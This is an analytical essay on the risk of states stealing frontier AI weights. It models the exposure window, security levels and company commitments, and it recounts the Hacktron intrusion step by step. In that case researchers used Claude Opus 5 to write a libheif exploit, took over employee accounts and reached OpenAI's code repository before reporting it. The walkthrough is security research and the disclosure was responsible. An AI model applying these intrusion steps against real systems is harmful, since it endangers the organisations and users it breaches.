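The exposure window, *W*, runs from the date when losing a model's weights becomes very dangerous to the date when security can withstand top-priority state attacks. To estimate the risk, suppose that states succeed in stealing such weights at an average rate of *h* times a year. Split the window into *m* short, equal periods. The chance of a theft in each is about *hW*/*m*, so the chance of getting through all of them safely is (1 − *hW*/*m*)^*m*. As the periods get shorter, this approaches e^(−*hW*), and the chance of at least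 one theft during the window is

1 − e^(−*hW*)

| Case | *h* (thefts a year) | *W* | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.7 | 15 months | 58% |
| Security is ready nine months earlier | 0.7 | 6 months | 30% |
| Thefts succeed half as often | 0.35 | 15 months | 35% |
| Both | 0.35 | 6 months | 16% |

Halving *W* would help exactly as much as halving *h*, because the result depends only on their product. But shortening *W* requires a company to finish its strongest defences sooner, whereas it can lower *h* now with partial defences, such as letting fewer people copy the weights.

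An *h* of 0.7 means an even chance of theft each year, which is a pessimistic assumption, though nobody has measured the real rate. Greenblatt's standard for "state-proof" security, an 80 to 90% chance of safety over two years, corresponds to an *h* of about 0.05 to 0.11.

The rate probably wouldn't stay constant either, since states would try harder as the model became more useful. If *h* rose steadily from 0.2 to 1.2 over the 15 months, the chance of theft would still be 58%. But ending the window after six months would cut it to 18%, compared with 30% at a constant rate, because the company would avoid the most dangerous months.

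### A gap that can widen

Because RAND's security levels depend on the attackers they stop, a company that reaches a level and then stands still will slip below it as attackers improve. If its defences are *G* levels short and gain *d* levels a year, while attackers gain *a* levels a year, the gap closes in

*G* / (*d* − *a*) years.

A gap of two levels closes in four years if defence gains 0.8 of a level a year and attackers gain 0.3. It stays the same if the rates are equal, and it grows if attackers improve faster.

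| Attackers' gain per year | Time to close two levels if defence gains 0.8 a year | If defence gains 1.2 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 years | 2.2 years |
| 0.5 | 6.7 years | 2.9 years |
| 0.7 | 20 years | 4 years |
| 0.8 | Never | 5 years |

When the two rates are close, a small change in either can move the finishing date by a decade. The levels are also a rough unit of progress, because the steps between them are not equal. RAND defines an OC5 operation as having a hundred times the budget and ten times the staff of an OC4 operation, so the last step is probably the hardest.

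There is little evidence on how fast companies move up the security levels. In February 2024 Jeffrey Ladish guessed that most leading AI companies were between SL2 and SL3. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most were just finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3, though a few might have been starting on SL4 and some were much further behind. Taken at face value, these guesses suggest that a typical company gained at most half a level in 15 months, or 0.4 of a level a year. But Ladish and Thiergart may have judged the levels differently, and neither had an audit to rely on.

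Other signs are mixed. According to Ladish, Anthropic's security team grew from two part-time staff in 2022 to a few dozen people by early 2024. Thiergart said in 2025 that researchers at AI companies still sometimes kept weights on their own machines, including laptops, which falls short even of SL2.

### When the danger and the defences are due

Anthropic says in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, as of October 2026, that it is plausible that "as soon as early 2027" its AI systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons development and AI. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

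The start of the window may be hard to recognise. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the threshold for automated AI research is met if models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI capabilities advance twice as fast as they otherwise would, probably because of automation. A company might confirm the second condition only after months of faster progress. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low that month but was less confident, because its best task-based tests had become too easy to be informative.

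AI models have already reached some dangerous capabilities. Anthropic says its most powerful models could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Terrorists and criminals are the most worrying thieves in that case, so the exposure window ends when security reaches about SL3. A state is more likely to want a model for research, and that window ends at SL5.

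RAND estimated in 2024 that the missing SL5 measures would take about five years to develop and install, which means mid-2029. In May 2025 Thiergart hoped to give companies the option of SL5 within three years, and the SL5 Task Force now aims for 2028 or 2029. *AI Security Priorities*, published in 2026, predicts that SL5 will take at least five more years, which means 2031 or later. The table combines these dates, using March 2027 for "early 2027" and December 2028 for the Task Force's target.

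| Danger begins | SL5 is ready | Exposure window | Chance of theft if *h* is 0.7 | If *h* is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | December 2028 | 21 months | 71% | 16% |
| March 2027 | June 2029 | 27 months | 79% | 20% |
| March 2027 | June 2031 | 51 months | 95% | 35% |
| March 2028 | December 2028 | 9 months | 41% | 7% |
| March 2028 | June 2029 | 15 months | 58% | 12% |
| March 2028 | June 2031 | 39 months | 90% | 28% |

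Every combination of dates leaves a window, but Anthropic's date is the earliest it considers plausible, and OpenAI's is a goal it may miss. The security dates may slip too, and the Task Force's target only gives companies the option of SL5, which could then take up to six months to switch on. A company that had everything built but waited until the danger began to switch it on could still have a six-month window, or a 30% chance of theft if *h* is 0.7.

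The answer depends more on *h* than on the dates. Someone who puts *h* at 0.1 expects no theft even over the longest window, while someone who puts it at 0.7 expects a theft in every case but one.

### What companies have promised

Most companies' security plans are voluntary. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of frontier AI, according to a count by Bengio and colleagues.

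Anthropic's history shows how such promises can weaken. Its earlier policy set in advance which safeguards a model would need once it reached certain capabilities. In May 2025, the month it activated AI Safety Level 3 for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed that level's security standard so that it no longer required protection against any sophisticated insider or any insider a state had compromised. Previously, the only insiders the standard had excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state.

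In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and separated what it plans to do from what it thinks the industry should do. Anthropic (2026) explained that one company might not be able to adopt some of the strongest safeguards alone, and cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was not yet possible. Anthropic also worried that if careful companies paused to add protections, the least careful would set the pace of AI development.

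The July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy recommends that AI developers whose models can automate AI research have security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". Anthropic says it can't commit to following this recommendation alone. It plans to fund ambitious security research, keep detailed logs of AI development and have AI check those logs for signs of theft or sabotage. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the rewrite leaves almost no meaningful commitments about when to release a model, because the company must make a good argument for safety but also decides what counts as one.

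The roadmap contains dated security goals, which Anthropic describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. Anthropic aims to complete a strong majority of a long list of improvements to protect its weights and training systems by 1 July 2027. It added the physical security of data centres to this work only in October 2026, as it began to build more of its own. The July 2027 deadline is several months after the earliest date Anthropic thinks its models might automate research.

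In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI promised to halt development of a model with the most dangerous capabilities until it had specified adequate security. The framework also allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it conducts frontier training without live internet access. It made that change to contain its own models, but the change also removes a route for thieves.

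Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 recommended roughly SL4 for models that can fully automate AI research. It added that such measures do much less good if only some developers adopt them.

None of these documents commits a company to SL5, even for models that could automate research. Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft SL5 standard, but Thiergart and colleagues note that contributors don't necessarily endorse it. The lack of commitments supports the doomers' prediction that companies won't accept the cost of the strongest protection. It is weaker evidence about the security companies actually have, because a company can keep improving its defences after dropping a promise, or meet a promise that its lawyers worded to be easy to meet.

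### The Hacktron intrusion

In July 2026 three researchers from Hacktron, a security startup, used Claude to get from OpenAI's public user forum to its internal systems in less than 72 hours, according to Jungco (2026), in *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Breach OpenAI in 72 Hours*. Trent (2026), in *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did*, describes how they did it:

1. The forum let users upload images and relied on a program called libheif to decode iPhone photos. Its copy of libheif had a flaw that let a specially made image run an attacker's code. A fix already existed, but nobody had labelled it as a security fix, and the forum's copy didn't include it.
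2. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.8 to write an exploit. It produced one that worked only with a standard protection switched off, and several more sessions didn't get past that protection.
3. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on the evening of 24 July. The new model produced a working exploit in about three hours, and by the next morning the researchers controlled the forum's server.
4. OpenAI employees had signed in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts. A mistake in the sign-in system let the researchers use data from the forum to take over employees' ChatGPT and Codex accounts.
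5. An employee's Codex account was connected to OpenAI's private code repository. The researchers proposed a harmless change to one file to prove they had access, then stopped and reported the problem.

OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after receiving the report and paid the researchers $6,500 through its bug bounty programme.

The OpenAI repository that the researchers accessed contained code but no model weights, according to 第一财经's *三人团队、一个Claude，攻破OpenAI内部代码库* (2026). But Deutscher's *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that it held "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets". The intrusion therefore supports Brundage's view that methods are harder to protect than weights. It didn't test the defences around the weights, because the researchers never tried to get through them.

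Trent puts more blame on poor patching and the sign-in mistake than on Claude. Both were ordinary failures that OpenAI could have avoided. People chose the target and found the sign-in mistake, while Claude mainly sped up the work, since writing such an exploit used to take a specialist weeks.

The attack was also cheap. Trent reports that the researchers spent less than $3,000 on AI usage across a wider campaign that targeted the same kind of flaw at several companies, including Slack and Meta. Hacktron says only Shopify noticed. The spending fits RAND's OC2 class, although that class assumes only one professional.

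Anyone who judged the forum safe because the best available model couldn't break into it would have been wrong a day later. So a company can't rely for long on testing its defences against current models. If its own unreleased models are better at hacking than any public one, it can use them to run the same tests before attackers get something similar.

OpenAI's response shows how much a company can repair once it makes security a priority. 第一财经 reports that, according to OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the company at one point moved about a quarter of its production engineers to defence, and that they found and fixed some serious problems. However, this took those engineers away from their other work.

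The same year Hacktron got in, other attackers compromised OpenAI employees' devices through infected third-party software, according to Daily Security Review's *OpenAI Confirms Breach via Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack*. A related campaign hit Mistral, and criminals offered about 450 of its code repositories for sale.

### AI and the cryptography around the weights

In July 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a weakness in HAWK, a proposed method for making digital signatures that a quantum computer couldn't forge. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard and had survived two years of expert review. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, the attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing to find, and it effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. A key that should take 2^128 steps to break would take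 only 2^64, about 18 billion billion times fewer. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

Nobody was using HAWK yet, so this discovery helped defenders. But on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that they had separately found weaknesses in cryptography that already protects parts of the internet. They didn't name the algorithms or describe their methods, and said there was no immediate threat to the public. Newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers aren't affected, and both companies plan to switch to them in the first half of 2027.

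Such weaknesses matter for the SL5 design, which relies on cryptography to protect disks in transit, secure the links between sites and verify approved code. An attacker who could forge signatures could run malware in enclaves that accept only signed code. Using two encryption devices from different makers wouldn't help if both relied on the same broken algorithm. The companies found no flaw in the newer standards, so defenders can switch to those. A thief who had recorded encrypted transfers before the switch might still read them years later, though by then most of the models in them would be out of date.

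The companies published their warning because they wanted others to prepare. A state that made the same discovery could keep it secret and use it, as the NSA once did with differential cryptanalysis.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

AI can find flaws for both attackers and defenders, and the most important factor is how long each flaw stays usable. An attacker's stock of zero-days is roughly the number it finds each year multiplied by the number of years each one lasts. A state that finds 12 a year, each lasting five years, would have about 60, which by RAND's reasoning is enough to break through more than one layer of defence.

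| Flaws the state finds each year | How long each stays usable | Flaws ready to use |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 years | 60 |
| 36 | 5 years | 180 |
| 36 | 1 year | 36 |
| 36 | 3 months | 9 |

If AI triples the state's discoveries and defenders do nothing new, the state has 180 usable flaws. If defenders also use AI and fix each flaw within three months, it has only nine. Defenders can therefore gain even while attackers get better, but only if companies install fixes quickly. The fix for libheif was about a year old when Hacktron used the flaw, and with delays that long the state would have 36 usable flaws.

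Measurements from 2026 show AI helping both sides. Willison, a programmer, reports results from ExploitGym, a test in which AI agents try to exploit 898 real-world vulnerabilities. Claude Mythos Preview exploited 157 of them (about 17%), GPT-5.5 exploited 120, GPT-5.4 exploited 54, and the remaining systems exploited fewer than 15 each. Hacktron's experience with Opus 5 suggests that such scores go out of date quickly.

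On the defenders' side, SitePoint reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of them serious. The two results aren't directly comparable, because ExploitGym tests whether models can turn known flaws into working attacks, while the Firefox work involved finding new flaws, and neither result measures how many flaws remain.

Developers can give defenders a head start. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave organisations including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation access to Mythos Preview before the public could use it, along with usage credits that Security Frontier's *When the Attacker Is an Agent* puts at $100 million. Such a head start ends when attackers get an equally good model, and it would end at once if a state stole the weights. The security of much other software therefore now depends partly on the security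 of the model.

Defenders can also remove whole kinds of flaw. The libheif bug let an image overwrite memory it shouldn't have reached, and the programming language Rust prevents such errors in most code. Rewriting old programs in Rust used to be too slow for most companies. In July 2026 Jarred Sumner described in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how Claude had converted a program of about 535,000 lines in 11 days with one engineer supervising. But a rewrite can introduce new mistakes, and it wouldn't have fixed the error in OpenAI's sign-in system over who could use which login.

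Formal verification goes further by using mathematical proof to show that a program always obeys a stated rule, such as never sending out more than a certain amount of data. It has been rare because it takes so much expert work. An early proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel of under 10,000 lines, took about 20 person-years. AI models are now very good at writing proofs that a computer can check, so verification should take far less of that work. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked formal verification ninth in importance and AI that writes more secure code fifth. But a proof covers only the stated rule and assumes that the hardware works as described, so it wouldn't stop a spy who tampers with the hardware or an attack that the rule's author hadn't thought of.

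AI probably helps weak attackers more than the strongest states, which already employ experts with unpublished methods. This could increase *h* by creating more capable thieves, even if OC5 operations improve slowly. But weaker groups are also the ones a company can stop by fixing vulnerabilities quickly and using well-designed software.

### Work that takes years

A company can repair a program and install the new version in a day, but a shielded room takes longer because it needs a site, a design, a builder and an inspection. A new security feature in an AI chip has to enter the design early, and chipmakers then take years to develop it. A customer who asks for one after the design is settled has to wait for a later chip.

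Vetting also takes time, especially if it depends on government records. AI can read forms and flag inconsistencies, but it can't make an agency share its files.

The slowest of these jobs limits the benefit of faster programming. Suppose a company needs two years of software work and three years of construction, and does both at once. If AI makes the software work ten times faster, the project still takes three years. If the company can't start building until the software is ready, the total falls from five years to 3.2. In either case, starting construction early would help more than speeding up the software work.

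Anthropic's isolation project illustrates how hard it is for security to keep pace with AI capability. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, the company was considering a small-scale model of a highly secure research environment in February 2026, with isolated networks and matching physical controls. In May it postponed the first phase from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on general improvements. It also said initial discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed".

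By October Anthropic had built a prototype and was running real kinds of work in it to measure the loss of productivity. The software work had gone from doubt to a working trial in five months. The company had also listed the controls it would need and begun installing them, and it planned to run models in isolated environments soon. But it had given little attention to physical security controls, which take longer to put in place. When Anthropic publishes the productivity figures, they could replace some of the guesses about how much isolation slows work.

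Attackers have slow work too. AI can help a state write exploits, but recruiting an employee or placing an agent in a chip factory still takes years. The near-term danger is that attackers benefit from AI as soon as they can run it, while defenders need finished buildings as well as faster software. In the earlier example, a gap of two levels closed in four years. If AI raises the attackers' gain from 0.3 to 0.7 of a level a year immediately, but raises the defenders' from 0.8 to 1.2 only after two years, the same gap takes 5.6 years to close, even though AI eventually helps both sides equally.

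### Which rates favour each side

If attackers improve at least as fast as defenders, the doomers are right that the gap won't close. By the rough estimates of companies' progress up to 2025, that would be the case if attackers improve by 0.4 of a level a year or more. Waiting for SL5 would then be pointless, but spending could still lower *h*, and a company could still choose not to build a dangerous model.

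The doomers can also be right in practice if the gap closes too late. Suppose companies are two levels short in December 2026, defence gains 0.8 levels a year and attackers gain 0.3. Companies then reach SL5 in December 2030. If the danger begins in March 2028, they are exposed for 33 months. At these rates of improvement, the chance of theft in that time is 85% if *h* is 0.7 and 24% if *h* is 0.1.

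With the same starting gap and danger date, the table gives the conditions for keeping the chance of theft during the window to 20%.

| *h* (thefts a year) | Longest acceptable window | How much faster than attackers defence must improve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27 months | 0.6 of a level a year |
| 0.35 | 8 months | 1.1 levels a year |
| 0.7 | 4 months | 1.3 levels a year |
| 2 | 1 month | 1.5 levels a year |

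With an optimistic *h* of 0.1, defence needs to pull ahead only slightly faster than in the four-year example. With an *h* of 0.7, it needs more than twice that pace, which would probably require companies to start construction now and governments to help with vetting and chips.

Investment can be worthwhile without meeting the 20% standard. Raising defence's gain from 0.8 to 1.2 a year would bring SL5 forward to early 2029 and cut the window from 33 months to about 12. At an *h* of 0.7, the chance of theft would fall from 85% to 49%. That 36-point reduction would be worth $36 billion under the break-even rule if a theft would do $100 billion of damage.

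Shortening the window by a given amount lowers the chance of theft much less when the window is very long. At an *h* of 0.7, cutting nine months from a 15-month window lowers the chance by almost 29 percentage points, but cutting nine months from a 51-month window lowers it by only 3.5. Someone who expects dangerous models in early 2027 and SL5 in 2031 therefore has reason to doubt that a modest speed-up would help much, though anyone who expects a short window has reason to spend heavily to close it.

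Delaying dangerous models shortens the window as effectively as speeding up security. If companies held back models that automate research until December 2028, nine months after OpenAI's target, defence would need to outpace attackers by 0.9 of a level a year instead of 1.3 to meet the 20% standard at an *h* of 0.7. A delay by one company shortens the window only for its own weights, and a thief might find a competitor's model just as useful. Anthropic plans to publish proposals by 15 January 2027 for how governments could influence the pace of AI development, or explain why it has decided not to.
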